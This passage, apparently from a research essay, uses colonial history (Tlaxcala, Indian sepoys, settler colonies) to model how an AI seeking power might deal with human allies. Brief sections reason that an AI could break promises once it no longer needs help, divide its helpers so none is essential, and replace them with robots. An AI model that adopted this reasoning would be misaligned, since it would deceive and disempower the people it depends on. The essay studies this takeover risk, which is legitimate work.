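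The painting reminded a king who had never been to Mexico how much Tlaxcala had done for him, and implied that he owed it something in return. It also appealed to his interest in showing other subjects that loyalty was rewarded. It left things out, too. Gibson thinks the Tlaxcalans told the king nothing about the battles of 1519, so that they seemed to have been friends from the start. He says Tlaxcala won its privileges partly by distorting its own history. Cortés had done much the same in his letters, for the same reason.

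Tlaxcala's petitions were weak because the king lost little by refusing them. It had to keep petitioning, even for privileges it had already been granted. The Newberry Library's *Concessions and privileges granted to the Tlaxcalan Indians by the Spanish monarchs* contains copies of its privileges dated between 1732 and 1808. Tlaxcalans were still reminding the Crown of their ancestors' service nearly three centuries after the siege.

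### The native conquerors of Guatemala

The soldiers from central Mexico and Oaxaca who invaded Guatemala with the Spaniards gained very little from a royal decree in their favour. *«Por ser valientes»* (Matthew 2015) examines the 423-folio record of the case they and their children brought against paying tribute.

The witnesses described a much larger native army than the one in the best-known chronicle. Its author, Bernal Díaz, mentions only 300 allies, who left Mexico City with Pedro de Alvarado, the commander of the first invasion. But many more joined along the way. One Tlaxcalan remembered 2,000 or 3,000, and a Spanish veteran said about 7,000, though he may have been adding several campaigns together. Matthew uses a figure of about 4,000, alongside 300 to 400 Spaniards. The native witnesses had a reason to exaggerate, but the Spanish witnesses had less reason to, and their figures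 were no lower.

Many of these soldiers settled in Ciudad Vieja, near the Spanish capital of Guatemala. In 1532 the queen exempted native conquerors from encomienda and labour drafts, and the king confirmed the exemptions in 1543. The colonial authorities still demanded tribute from them. In January 1564 two leaders of Ciudad Vieja, Francisco de Oñate and Juan de Tapia, petitioned the Crown to respect their privileges. Other native communities in the area sent the king humble appeals, but Oñate and Tapia used the legal form that Spanish conquerors used to claim their rewards. Twenty-two Spaniards and seven Nahuas testified for them.

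A year later the governor of Guatemala sent the file to the Council of the Indies, which ran the American colonies from Spain. He ordered the petitioners to pay tribute like everyone else while they waited. A delegation went to Mexico City in 1566 to protest. The Council decided against them in February 1571.

They appealed, and in 1573 they submitted a second petition of nearly 400 pages. The first had grown to cover all the native conquerors who came from Mexico, as well as some Maya groups who had joined the Spaniards in Guatemala. The second left the Maya out. Perhaps the petitioners thought a smaller group would have a better chance, since the Crown would lose less tribute. They argued that they were nobles, warriors and good Christians, equal to the Spanish conquerors and superior to the people they had conquered together. Matthew finds the second petition's questions insistent and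 sometimes desperate, and thinks the petitioners felt betrayed.

The allies got relief only in 1622, 90 years after the queen's decree, and only from part of the tribute that the local Maya paid. The four Nahua witnesses of 1573 were already old men, so hardly anyone who fought in the invasion can have lived to benefit. But the fighters' descendants kept the privileges they had won, and their identity as conquerors, until the end of colonial rule.

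### Allies who did worse

The Maya left out of the second petition had already suffered more. During the 1520s the Spaniards used the two strongest peoples of the Guatemalan highlands, the K'iche' and the Kaqchikel, against each other, and occasionally attacked their own Maya allies.

Other native soldiers had no choice. Francisco de Montejo, the conqueror of Yucatán, held the town of Azcapotzalco, near Mexico City, in encomienda and took some of its people on his campaigns. According to a royal order of 1550, which appears in Sullivan's *Apoyo de indígenas foráneos en la conquista española de Yucatán* (2024), most of them died and few or none came home. In about twenty years the town shrank from 10,000 or 12,000 households to no more than 800. The order also mentions a great epidemic, and Sullivan doubts that Montejo took very many people, so disease probably caused most of the decline.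 In the 1570s native veterans and their families in Yucatán asked the Crown to free them from tribute or, failing that, to let them return to their homelands.

In Peru, the Incas had ruled the Huancas for a few generations when Pizarro arrived, and from 1533 the Huancas gave him soldiers, porters and food. They recorded what they supplied on knotted cords, and around 1560 their lords presented the totals to the royal court in Lima, much as Tlaxcala's leaders used their painting. One lord's son went to Spain and won a coat of arms. But the Huancas remained in encomienda and continued to pay tribute, so they gained less from their alliance than Tlaxcala did.

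Miller's claim therefore fits Tlaxcala, and especially its nobles, much better than the Spaniards' allies in general. Kokotajlo's claim fits most of the other allies better, although "betray" suggests a single decision to cheat them. The Guatemalan veterans lost most of what the queen had promised because officials ignored her decree and the Council of the Indies then refused to enforce it.

### Why the Crown kept some promises

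The Crown mostly kept the promises that cost it little. The artist who painted the parchment for Tlaxcala's coat of arms received three ducats. Keeping Tlaxcala out of encomienda may even have benefited the emperor, because its tribute went to him rather than to a colonist who might become too powerful. Exempting these allies from tribute would have cost the Crown money every year, and neither Tlaxcala nor the Guatemalan veterans got a full exemption.

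The allies also benefited from divisions among the Spaniards. Tlaxcala's leaders could appeal directly to the king, whose interests differed from the settlers'. The courts accepted petitions from native people, heard Spanish witnesses on their behalf and allowed appeals. But the courts belonged to the Crown, so they were more useful against a greedy colonist than against the royal treasury. Distance also weakened royal protection, since the king could forbid land grants in Tlaxcala but officials an ocean away continued to make them.

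New wars gave the Crown another reason to treat its allies well. In 1591 Tlaxcala could again ask for good terms in advance because the viceroy needed its help. But its bargaining position was weaker than the charter suggests. Gibson notes that some Tlaxcalans joined the northern expeditions to escape conditions at home.

An AI might have similar reasons to keep its word for a while. Miller imagines several groups of AI systems competing for power, and an AI in that position might need human allies more than once. Suppose that keeping its promises to one ally means giving up 5 units of value a year, but that if it breaks them, nobody will trust it and it will lose 40 units the next time it needs human help. If the chance of needing help in a given year is 20%, its reputation is worth 8 units a year, and it should keep its promises. If the chance falls to 5%, its reputation is worth only 2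 units a year, and the AI gains by breaking its promises. Spain still had frontiers to settle 70 years after the fall of Tenochtitlan, but an AI that controlled the whole world and had robots to do its work might never need another ally.

An AI's former allies might also have nobody to appeal to. Tlaxcala could complain to the Spanish king about the settlers because the king and the settlers wanted different things, but copies of one AI might all want the same thing. A rival AI could act on the former allies' complaints if it were strong enough to enforce its decisions and had some reason to care about them. Human courts could do so only while people could still force the AI to obey court rulings.

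## How Indian soldiers bargained with British rulers, and whether dependence on them ended

Unlike Tlaxcala's leaders, who petitioned their king, Indian soldiers (sepoys) bargained mostly by refusing to march. They had been doing this for decades when, in 1857, most of the regular troops in the East India Company's largest army mutinied or were disarmed. Britain defeated the mutineers, rebuilt the army so that no single group could do as much damage again, and ruled India for another 90 years.

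### Who the sepoys were and what they earned

The Company had separate armies in Bengal, Madras and Bombay. According to the National Army Museum, they began as a handful of guards at trading posts and grew from the 1740s, when the rivalry between Britain and France spread to India. Herring writes that the Company wanted Indian soldiers because they were cheaper than Europeans, easy to recruit and used to a climate that made newcomers ill.

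In 1857 the Bengal Army had about 136,000 of the East India Company's 232,000 Indian soldiers. *The Bengal Army and the outbreak of the Indian Mutiny* (David, 2001) shows that it recruited most of its infantry from a small part of northern India. The men came mainly from Oudh, a kingdom Britain annexed in 1856, and from neighbouring districts. Most were Brahmins or Rajputs, two high Hindu castes, which supplied 78% of one battalion raised in 1814–15. Officers encouraged sepoys on leave to bring back recruits from their own villages, because a serving soldier could vouch for them. This recruited reliable men cheaply, but it gave a few communities control over who got the jobs.

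An infantry sepoy earned seven rupees a month when a field labourer earned between two and six. David notes that the Company paid regularly and gave pensions, which few Indian rulers did. Soldiers from Oudh could also send petitions through the British representative at its court, where these carried more weight than bribes. Sitaram Pandy, a Brahmin who later wrote a memoir, joined in 1812 with the approval of his father, who was fighting a lawsuit over a mango grove.

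The army offered ambitious men much less. Even the most senior Indian officer, who had usually waited decades for promotion, ranked below a newly arrived British teenager.

### What sepoys won by refusing

Sepoys often quarrelled with the government over batta, an extra allowance for service in the field, and so did British officers. In 1766 about 200 officers agreed to resign together when Robert Clive, the governor of Bengal, cut their batta. So a ruler who relied on his own countrymen could also face a strike.

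In 1843 Britain annexed Sind, an unhealthy and expensive province in what is now Pakistan. The government ordered four Bengal regiments there without the ration money that troops had received during the conquest, and all four objected. The government disbanded one regiment, sentenced 38 men from another to punishments ranging from five years in prison to death, and discharged 281 men from the other two. Many of the men who took part were therefore no longer in the army when their refusal brought a concession in 1845. A new governor-general, Henry Hardinge, gave soldiers stationed in Sind two extra rupees a month, although he also made compensation for high food prices less generous.

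Hardinge thought that sepoys did not see this kind of bargaining as disloyal. David reports that they considered it a legitimate "means to obtain a justifiable end". A Madras cavalry regiment did better than the men sent to Sind. When its soldiers learned that a distant posting was permanent and carried no extra allowances, they swore to stand by one another and returned to duty only after the government raised their pay.

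Most Bengal infantrymen also had the right to refuse service overseas. Many high-caste Hindus believed they would lose their caste if they crossed the sea. In 1852 the government asked the 38th regiment to volunteer to sail to Burma, but its colonel pressed the men so hard that they suspected a trick and refused. The governor-general, Lord Dalhousie, admitted that they had not disobeyed any order he was entitled to give. The army sent them overland to Dacca instead, where many died of fever and other illnesses.

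About a quarter of the Bombay Army's men were high-caste Hindus from the same part of India as the Bengal sepoys, yet they sailed to fight in Persia in 1856–57 without protest. John Jacob, a Bombay officer, concluded that Bengal sepoys talked about caste to keep power in their own hands. That is too cynical, since a sepoy could sincerely fear losing his caste and also know that this fear helped him in arguments with his colonel. But the comparison suggests that the right not to serve overseas was partly a term of employment that Bengal sepoys had won and wanted to keep.

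Sepoys never used their leverage to raise their basic pay, which stayed at seven rupees throughout the first half of the century while the price of grain nearly doubled. This was partly because British conquests had left soldiers with fewer other employers, so the army could easily replace any one man, though not a whole regiment that it needed at the front the next month. Rising prices also made soldiers poorer only gradually, whereas an order to march gave them all a reason to refuse on the same day.

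### Vellore and Barrackpore

The first large and violent mutiny broke out in July 1806 at Vellore, a fort in southern India. The Madras Army had banned beards, caste marks and earrings on parade, and had replaced turbans with a round hat with a leather cockade. Sepoys killed more than 100 Europeans before cavalry and artillery from a nearby town retook the fort the same day. About 350 sepoys died, around 100 of them executed without trial.

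The government withdrew the dress rules and promised not to interfere with religion. But unrest spread to other stations even after the rules had gone, which David takes as a sign that the men had other grievances. The sons of Tipu Sultan, a ruler the British had overthrown, were living in the fort, and there was also some evidence of a plot to restore them to power.

In 1824, at Barrackpore, near Calcutta, the army fired on sepoys who had not attacked anyone. It had ordered three regiments that had just marched nearly 1,000 miles to march another 500 towards Burma. The army had already bought almost every bullock in the area for a different expedition, and the sepoys had to pay to transport their own baggage. The 47th regiment refused to move without bullocks or double batta (a field allowance). By David's account, the men increased their demands after their colonel offered to pay for the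 bullocks himself, so they may also have wanted to avoid a war that was going badly.

The commander-in-chief, Edward Paget, told the sepoys to lay down their weapons before he would discuss anything. When they did not, he opened fire with cannon. His troops killed about 180 men, though contemporary estimates ran from 100 to 600. Afterwards they found that the sepoys' muskets were not loaded. The army hanged twelve men and disbanded the regiment. It later granted the concessions that the 47th had asked for to regiments enlisted for service anywhere.

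Paget could refuse to bargain because he had other troops. Two British regiments took part in the attack, but so did sepoys from the two other Indian regiments that had orders to march.

### The rising of 1857

By the 1850s Bengal sepoys knew how much the British needed them. John Kaye, the first major historian of the mutiny, thought this knowledge had made them more demanding. The historian Thomas Metcalf wrote that many sepoys believed British rule would collapse without them. British officers could not hide from sepoys how few British soldiers there were, whereas Cortés had kept his allies from learning that he would soon run short of gunpowder.

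Sepoys were also beginning to lose their privileges. The annexation of Oudh in 1856 ended the special treatment of soldiers' petitions there. The same year, the government required all new recruits to serve overseas if ordered. It had been recruiting more men from outside the old communities, including Sikhs from the Punjab, in the north-west. The historian Eric Stokes argued that high-caste sepoys feared losing their near-monopoly on army jobs.

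In early 1857, a rumour spread that the army had greased its new rifle cartridges with cow and pig fat, which would offend both Hindus and Muslims. At Meerut, north-east of Delhi, 85 cavalrymen refused to use the cartridges they were given, and a court martial sentenced them to up to ten years' hard labour. Their comrades mutinied on 10 May, marched to Delhi and put themselves under the Mughal emperor.

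David estimates that about 40,000 of the Bengal Army's roughly 73,000 regular Indian soldiers, or 55%, had mutinied by the end of the year. He estimates that the British had disarmed or disbanded nearly 27,000 more, and that only about 6,000 remained loyal and armed. Some mutineers went home, while some of the disarmed men joined the fighting. Including irregular troops, he thinks about 50,000 trained soldiers fought the British.

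The Bombay Army had only a few mutinies and sent many units against the rebels. The Madras Army had none, though two of its regiments seemed close to mutiny. Madras recruited mostly from southern India, so its soldiers had few relatives or neighbours in the Bengal Army. Bombay had many men from the same region as the Bengal sepoys, but it mixed castes within its regiments and promoted by merit. One Brahmin corporal left a Bengal regiment because a low-caste man had been promoted, but later served happily under low-caste officers in Bombay. He explained that men in Bombay took pride in their regiment rather than in their caste, as they did in his home region.

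Historians disagree about what the mutineers wanted. Most twentieth-century historians thought the mutineers were mainly defending their religion. David argues that poor pay and career prospects mattered more. He points out that many regiments kept their ranks and flags and looked for a new employer. At Jhansi, mutineers offered 12 rupees a month to anyone who joined them. This is good evidence that money mattered, but an army fighting for its religion would have needed pay and officers too. Some of his other evidence comes from British officers who testified after the mutiny, who may have found it easier to blame bad management than hatred of British rule.

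Other Indian soldiers, and Gurkhas from Nepal, were vital to the British victory. Britain had conquered the Sikh kingdom of the Punjab in the 1840s with the help of Bengal sepoys, so many Sikhs did not want those sepoys to win. They also remembered Mughal emperors as persecutors of their faith. British officials disarmed the Bengal regiments at Lahore, the Punjab's capital, within three days of the outbreak at Meerut. They then recruited thousands of Punjabis and sent men to the siege of Delhi, where Gurkhas were already fighting. The city fell in September, before most reinforcements from Britain had arrived. At Arrah, in Bihar, 50 military policemen, mostly Sikhs, and 18 civilians held a fortified building for eight days against more than 2,500 mutineers and thousands of other rebels.

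Britain might have won without these allies, since it had 98,000 European soldiers in India by 1859. But it would have had to hold out until those soldiers arrived, and a longer war might have persuaded more Indian rulers and soldiers to join the rebels.

### How Britain rebuilt the army

The British Crown took over the government of India from the Company in 1858. The next year, a royal commission on the army under Jonathan Peel, the war secretary, recommended about 80,000 European troops, with at most two Indian soldiers for each European in Bengal and three in Madras and Bombay.

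| Date | European troops | Indian troops | Indian soldiers per European |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1835 | 18,016 | 112,684 | 6.3 |
| 1857, before the mutiny | 45,522 | 232,224 | 5.1 |
| Peel Commission's proposal, 1859 | 80,000 | up to 190,000 | 2.4 |
| Before the First World War | | | about 2 |

The government also stationed one European regiment with every two Indian ones, so that mutineers would not find a major base undefended. It kept the artillery in European hands, apart from a few units such as mountain batteries, so Indian soldiers would have few heavy guns if they rebelled again. The Company's European regiments joined the British Army in 1860, but its Indian regiments stayed separate, according to FIBIS's *Armies in India*, a guide from a family-history society.

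The reformers did not want any one community to dominate again. Charles Wood, the minister responsible for India, hoped that if one regiment mutinied, the next would be "so alien that it would be ready to fire into it". In 1862 the government began to organise regiments in several ways. Some kept groups apart, either by recruiting from a single group or by giving each group its own company, while others mixed everyone together.

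Over the next two decades, officers reported that men who served together in mixed regiments stopped caring about their differences and became loyal to the regiment as a whole. The government feared that they might therefore mutiny together, so it abolished the fully mixed regiments in 1883. By 1893 only nine of the Bengal Army's 64 infantry regiments consisted of high-caste Hindus. Most recruits now came from the Punjab, Nepal and the north-west frontier.

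Indian soldiers gained something from the reforms. Regiments had six British officers instead of 24, so Indian officers had more responsibility, and many received higher pay. Uniforms became looser and cooler. But an ordinary infantryman still earned seven rupees a month, while the monthly cost of his food and other basics rose by more than a third between 1848 and 1875. By the late 1870s most regiments were short of men, and the commander of the Madras Army, Neville Chamberlain, blamed pay that had fallen behind that of other jobs. Young men who did not enlist thus helped to win a rise that generations of sepoys had failed to get. The government raised pay to nine rupees in 1895 and eleven in 1911, which made recruiting easier.

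Soldiers still occasionally refused orders. David cites a count of 15 mutinies between the 1880s and the 1930s, most of them small, peaceful protests about pay, promotion or conditions. The historian David Omissi compares them to strikes by industrial workers. The one exception was in Singapore in 1915, when half a regiment turned on its officers and 34 people died.

### Robinson's theory of collaboration

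In a 1972 essay, the British historian Ronald Robinson proposed a general theory of why European empires rose and fell. European governments would not pay for enough soldiers and officials to rule Asia and Africa alone, so they relied on local people who had their own reasons to cooperate. The bargain lasted as long as it benefited both sides. If the rulers demanded too much, their collaborators lost their followers or changed sides, and the rulers had to find new collaborators. When they could find no more, they had to leave.

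On this theory, the mutiny of 1857 failed to end British rule because Britain found other collaborators in time. The reforms that followed were meant to ensure that it could always find others.

Bührer and colleagues think Robinson divided people too neatly into colonisers and colonised, and paid too much attention to elites. Ordinary soldiers, clerks and interpreters also had some power to bargain. The word "collaboration" is also a problem because it suggests treason to many readers, particularly in Germany, France and former colonies. Colin Newbury proposed calling the two sides patrons and clients instead. These terms suit the early Company, which often began as the client of an Indian ruler, but Bührer and colleagues think they fit modern colonial states less well.

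Their most important criticism is that cooperation and coercion were often "two sides of the same coin". When people stopped cooperating, colonial governments usually tried to force them. At Barrackpore, for example, the army shot the men who asked for better terms and later gave those terms to others. Some people also cooperated with a government they disliked. Ghulam Husain Khan, whose family had served the Mughals, offered his services to the British in the 1770s even though he wrote that the Company was draining Bengal's wealth.

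A competing theory puts more weight on strength than on bargains. *The foundations of European Expansion and Dominion* (2010) argues that wherever one society is much more powerful than another, someone will try to exploit the difference, whatever reasons they give. This may better explain why Britain wanted an empire in India than how it kept one. Much of Britain's military strength there came from Indian soldiers, so Britain depended on their cooperation.

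### The end of British rule, 1942–1947

The Second World War severely tested that cooperation. In March 1942, as the Japanese army advanced through Burma, the British minister Stafford Cripps offered India self-government after the war if its leaders supported the war effort. The Indian National Congress, the main nationalist party, refused. Like the townspeople who would accept only gold from Cortés, its leaders wanted part of the reward in advance, in the form of real power during the war.

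In August, Congress called on the British to quit India. The government arrested its leaders, and within weeks soldiers and police had crushed most of the revolt that followed. The Indian Army grew from about 200,000 men in 1939 to more than two million by 1945, all of them volunteers. Britain could therefore govern without the support of the main nationalist party as long as it had enough soldiers and officials. But India's help was expensive. Britain had agreed to cover much of the cost of using Indian forces abroad, and it also bought Indian supplies, so by the end of the war it owed India about £1.3 billion.

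Thousands of Indian soldiers whom the Japanese had captured at Singapore changed sides and joined the Indian National Army, which fought against Britain. When the government tried three of the Indian National Army's officers after the war, people across India protested. The court sentenced the officers to transportation for life, but in January 1946 the commander-in-chief, Claude Auchinleck, cancelled that punishment because he feared that enforcing it would cause disorder in India and mutiny in his own army.

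The navy mutinied the next month. On 18 February sailors at a training base in Bombay went on strike over bad food and racist abuse from officers. Within days the strike had spread to about 20,000 sailors and most of the navy's ships. Leaders of both Congress and the Muslim League, the main Muslim party, urged them to surrender, and they did on 23 February. More than 200 people died in the riots and shooting in Bombay.

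The British cabinet had decided in January, before the mutiny, to send ministers to negotiate independence. The mutiny therefore cannot have caused that decision, but it may have made the negotiations more urgent. In February 1947 the prime minister, Clement Attlee, announced that Britain would leave by June 1948, and it left in August 1947.

The navy briefly withdrew its cooperation, but the army never did. S. L. Menezes, a historian and former Indian general whom David quotes, wrote that the army's loyalty was generally not in doubt until Britain announced the partition of India in June 1947. But nobody had asked the army to put down a nationwide revolt in 1946, and Auchinleck's decision suggests he did not want to find out whether it would. Even soldiers who have never refused an order can have leverage if their commander thinks they might refuse one.

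Robinson's theory therefore fits the end of British rule fairly well, as long as it counts cooperation that the rulers expected to lose. It leaves out Britain's heavy debt, its own soldiers' wish to go home, and American dislike of its empire. Robinson later wrote, with the historian Wm. Roger Louis, that American pressure played a large part in the end of British rule in Africa. It is hard to say how much each cause mattered in India, partly because the people who described these events had reasons to slant their accounts. *Responses to Empire* warns that much writing on the period reflects either Indian nationalism or British efforts to justify the empire. A nationalist might exaggerate the naval mutiny, while a retired British official might prefer to remember independence as something Britain gave freely.

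### Whether dependence faded or changed form

Britain depended on Indian soldiers from the conquest until it left. After 1857 it reduced the leverage of each group of soldiers much more than it reduced its dependence on all of them together. Suppose, for illustration, that holding India is worth 100 to Britain, which has a 90% chance of keeping it with Indian troops and a 20% chance without them. If all the troops bargain as one, they can extract up to 70. Now suppose Britain divides them into ten groups, and losing any one group lowers its chance only from 90% to 87%. If the groups bargain separately, each can extract at most 3, for a total of at most 30. If all ten agree to refuse to serve, they can again extract up to 70.

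In 1857 the rebels could not unite the three presidency armies, let alone win over the Sikhs and Gurkhas. By the 1940s nationalist parties could reach people in every province, and the British had to worry that Indians of many communities would refuse to obey at the same time.

An AI could divide its human helpers in a similar way, so that none was essential. It might also be able to reduce its need for all of them together, which Britain could not do. British soldiers were the closest thing Britain had to copies, but they were expensive. Even a private in the Company's European regiments had earned over ten rupees a month to a sepoy's seven, before the cost of bringing him from Europe. British soldiers never made up more than about a third of Britain's peacetime army in India. When Britain needed to replace Indian soldiers, it mostly hired other Indians, who might one day side with the men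 they had replaced. An AI that replaced people with robots would not give its former helpers new human allies inside its forces.

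## Settler colonies, where conquerors brought their own population

Britain never had enough of its own people in India to do without Indian soldiers. But in North America, Australia and New Zealand, British settlers and their descendants came to outnumber the native peoples, and could then farm, fight and govern mostly without native help. These conquests are the closest human parallel to an AI that multiplies by copying itself.

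### Colonies that wanted the land

The historian Patrick Wolfe distinguished colonies that lived off native labour from colonies whose settlers wanted native land. In *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native* (Wolfe, 2006), he argued that settlers who want the land tend to eliminate native society and build a new one in its place. In The Pinky Show's interview *What is settler colonialism*, he said elimination could mean assimilation as well as killing, since assimilation gets rid of native people by turning them into settlers.

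Most real colonies were a mixture. Wolfe (2013) writes in *The Settler Complex* that settlers usually began by trying to get native people to work for them, and that a few industries, such as Andean mining and Australian cattle farming, continued to use native labour. Elsewhere settlers soon gave up, because native workers died of the diseases the settlers had brought, and those who were enslaved could escape to friends nearby. Wolfe adds that it made little sense for settlers to rely on people they were trying to get rid of.

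Settlers still needed workers, so they brought in slaves, convicts and indentured labourers (people bound by contract to work for some years), who were easier to control because they were far from home. Bienville, the founder of New Orleans, suggested sending local native people to the Caribbean in exchange for enslaved Africans. He reasoned that the native people could not escape from an island and that the Africans would be too afraid of the native people around them to run away in Louisiana, so neither group could withhold its labour by fleeing.

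Free settlers were harder to control. In *Observations Concerning the Increase of Mankind* (1751), Benjamin Franklin calculated that a slave in America cost more than a hired worker in England. He thought colonists bought slaves anyway because hired men kept leaving to start their own farms. Settlers therefore escaped the leverage of native workers partly by exploiting slaves, who had even less leverage.

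### How settlers came to outnumber native people

The Census Bureau's *Colonial and Pre-Federal Statistics* puts the population of the colonies that became the United States at about 50,000 in 1650, 250,000 in 1700 and 2.8 million in 1780, a doubling roughly every 23 years. These figures leave out nearly all native people. About a fifth of the people in the 1780 total were Black, and most of them were enslaved.

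Franklin attributed most of this growth to cheap land. A labourer could soon save enough to buy a farm, so couples married young and had about eight children, compared with four in Europe. If half the children grew up, the population would double every 20 years from births alone. He believed only about 80,000 English people had crossed the ocean, yet their descendants already numbered more than a million. Even if they doubled only every 25 years, he wrote, they would outnumber the people of England within a century. That rate would have produced 16 million people by 1850. The United States had 23 million by then, although immigration and new territory added to that total.

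Immigration could change the balance much faster than births, as it did in New Zealand. These figures come from Te Ara, the country's official online encyclopedia:

| Year | Settlers | Māori | Settlers per Māori |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1840 | 2,000 | 80,000 | 0.03 |
| 1858 | 59,000 | 56,000 | 1.1 |
| 1874 | 299,000 | 47,000 | 6.4 |
| 1881 | 488,000 | 46,000 | 10.6 |
| 1901 | 770,000 | 46,000 | 16.7 |

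The Māori figure for 1840 is an estimate, and Te Ara elsewhere gives a range of 70,000 to 90,000. The fall in the Māori population contributed to the change in the ratio of settlers to Māori but did not cause most of it. Even if there had still been 80,000 Māori in 1881, settlers would have outnumbered them six to one.

In 1840 Māori chiefs and the British Crown signed the Treaty of Waitangi. The caption to Te Ara's population graph *Ngā taupori Māori me te Pākehā, 1840-1881* suggests that many chiefs may have been willing to sign a partnership with the Crown because Māori were by far the larger group. The chiefs made the agreement when their position was strongest, but most of what it promised them lay in the future. From the 1870s, many settlers felt free to ignore the treaty, since Māori no longer had the political or economic strength to enforce it.

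### The middle ground around the Great Lakes

Native nations kept their leverage longer where settlers were scarce. France claimed a huge region around the Great Lakes, which it called the *pays d'en haut*, or upper country, but few French people lived there. The French and the region's Algonquian-speaking peoples worked out shared customs for dealing with each other, often based on misunderstandings that suited both sides. The historian Richard White called this relationship a "middle ground".

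According to a summary of White's *The Middle Ground* (1991), a middle ground between whites and Indians could arise only if the state was weak, power was fairly evenly balanced, neither side could get its way by force, and each wanted something from the other, such as trade goods. Deloria's *What Is the Middle Ground Anyway* quotes White's shorter version, that whites "could neither dictate to Indians nor ignore them". Deloria points out that one side could still sometimes dominate particular encounters, as long as neither was much stronger overall.

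Bührer and colleagues add that the idea fits only places where neither side could expect large-scale support from home. This condition matters most for the comparison with AI. A French trader at a remote fort had to get on with his neighbours because no army was coming to help. An AI with plenty of spare chips and robots could call up reinforcements whenever it wanted, so it would have much less reason to compromise. An AI short of either might have to compromise more, as the French did.

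### Pontiac's War

The French had maintained their alliances by giving guns, knives, tobacco and clothing to village chiefs. Sharing out these gifts raised the chiefs' standing and gave them a reason to stay on good terms with the French. In 1760 Britain captured Montreal, and its soldiers began moving into the French forts. An Ojibwe chief, Minavavana, reportedly told the first Englishman to reach one of the forts that Britain had conquered the French but not yet his people.

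But Jeffery Amherst, the British commander, believed that native nations would have to accept British rule now that France was gone, and that they could not seriously resist his army. In February 1761 he cut back the gifts, which he considered bribery. He also limited sales of gunpowder, which native people needed for hunting. William Johnson, an experienced British official, warned him that this was dangerous. Amherst had about 8,000 soldiers in North America but stationed only about 500 of them in the region where war was about to break out.

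In May 1763 the Odawa leader Pontiac besieged Fort Detroit. As the news spread, warriors from many nations joined in. They captured eight forts, killed about 450 soldiers and drove some 4,000 settlers from their homes, but they could not take Detroit or Fort Pitt. Many hoped France would return to help them, but it did not.

British expeditions in 1764 ended most of the fighting, though Britain could not conquer the region. Pontiac made peace in 1766 without giving up any land, prisoners or hostages. The British government abandoned Amherst's policies and rebuilt its relationship with the native nations on the French model. In October 1763 it had also issued a proclamation forbidding colonists to settle west of the Appalachian Mountains. Officials had already been preparing the proclamation and hurried it out after hearing of the war.

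Amherst was right that the native nations had lost a useful alternative to Britain. While France was there, each empire had to worry that a neglected ally would join the other. He was wrong, though, to think that Britain no longer needed anything from them. Britain could do without their help against France, but it still needed them not to attack its small, isolated garrisons, and gifts cost much less than a war. The native nations could therefore still bargain by threatening harm, even after they had little help to withhold.

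The historian Gregory Dowd argues that most of the nations in the war faced no immediate threat from settlement, although colonists had already pushed the Shawnees and Lenape out of lands further east. He thinks the British army's presence and its contempt for native people mattered more.

### How the middle ground closed

The proclamation did not keep settlers out for long. During the American Revolution many native nations fought for Britain, which also wanted to hold the colonists back. In 1783 Britain made peace and handed the land south of the Great Lakes to the United States without including its native allies in the negotiations.

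Britain held on to several forts in the region until 1796, and a confederacy of native nations continued to resist the Americans with some British help. The confederacy destroyed an American army in 1791. But after the Americans defeated it at the Battle of Fallen Timbers in 1794, the commander of a nearby British fort shut the gates against the retreating warriors because he did not want to start a war with the United States.

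Native nations got one more chance in the War of 1812, when the Shawnee leader Tecumseh allied with Britain, but he died in battle in 1813. In the peace treaty, the United States promised to restore the rights and lands native nations had held in 1811, but Britain did not enforce the promise. White ends his history of the middle ground in 1815.

By then settlers were arriving in large numbers. Ohio's population grew from about 45,000 in 1800 to more than 580,000 in 1820. This growth coincided with the loss of British support, so it is hard to say which did more damage. Losing an outside partner was probably not enough by itself, because in the 1760s, after France left, the nations around the lakes could still force Britain to change its policy. After 1815 they had no outside partner and faced a settler population that could easily replace its losses.

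The United States later removed native people from much of the land east of the Mississippi. Wolfe quotes the historian Ronald Takaki, who wrote that some 70,000 Choctaws, Creeks, Cherokees, Seminoles and Chickasaws lost their lands to make way for white settlers and cotton. Planters brought in hundreds of thousands of enslaved Black people to work the same land. The planters wanted the native people gone, but had a reason to keep the enslaved workers alive because they wanted their labour.

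### Native allies in settler colonies

Even settlers sometimes relied on native allies. In 1637, when New England had only a few thousand English colonists, about 90 Englishmen attacked a fortified Pequot village at Mystic, in what is now Connecticut. Mohegans and several hundred Narragansetts guided them there and surrounded the village. The English set it on fire and killed several hundred people, including many women and children. The Narragansetts protested that this way of fighting killed too many people.

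Helping the colonists did not protect the Narragansetts for long. The population of the English colonies grew from about 27,000 in 1640 to 112,000 in 1670. In 1675, when New England was at war with other native peoples, colonists attacked the officially neutral Narragansetts and killed hundreds of them. Mohegans fought on the English side, and the colonists could now fight one former ally as long as they kept the support of another.

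In Australia settlers relied on native fighters for much longer. The Queensland Native Mounted Police, a force of Aboriginal troopers under white officers, existed to protect settlers and put down Aboriginal resistance. The Queensland Native Mounted Police Research Database gives its dates as 1849 to 1904 and quotes the historian Henry Reynolds, who called it "the most violent organisation in Australian history". Settlers wrote to the colonial government asking for the force as soon as they moved into a new area, according to Professor Barker in CAMD's *Native Mounted Police camps in Qld*. Aboriginal groups held out longer in mountainous country, where horses were less useful. Around Laura, in the far north, the police operated for 20 years.

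The officers often recruited troopers from far away, as History Today's *Policing the Outback* notes. These men cannot have supplied much knowledge of local places or people. They were probably useful because they could track people and live in rough country, and perhaps because they cost less than white police. Being far from home would also have made it harder for them to desert or side with the people they were fighting, much as Bienville had hoped it would for his enslaved workers.

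It is hard to know how freely the Native Police in Queensland served. The Harry Gentle Resource Centre's *Mapping and tracking the Native Police in Moreton Bay and nearby districts* notes that empires often forced colonised people into such forces. *The Queensland native police and strategies of recruitment on the Queensland frontier* (Burke, Barker and colleagues, 2018) reports that historians have rarely studied how the Queensland force found its men. It describes many potential recruits as victims of the frontier war who had few other ways to survive. Such people had little power to bargain, however useful they were.

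The US Army used Apache scouts in the south-west because its own soldiers struggled to find Apache bands in the mountains. In August 1881, at Cibecue Creek in Arizona, soldiers arrested an Apache religious leader, and most of their scouts joined the fight against them. The army hanged three scouts but continued to employ others. In 1886, after thousands of soldiers had failed to catch the Apache leader Geronimo, two Apache men, Kayitah and Martine, found him and persuaded him to discuss surrender. The government then sent both men to Florida as prisoners, along with the people they had helped to capture.

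The scouts did work that the army could not easily do itself, but they had far less leverage than Tlaxcala. Cortés would probably have lost everything without his allies. The United States, which had 50 million people by 1880, could fail to catch Geronimo for years and still keep Arizona. An AI might likewise keep using a few human specialists long after it had replaced most workers. They would have little leverage if leaving their jobs undone did the AI little harm.

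### How fast settlers, robots and copies multiply

How long a growing population takes to catch up with a larger one depends on how quickly it doubles and how far behind it starts. If the larger population stays the same size,

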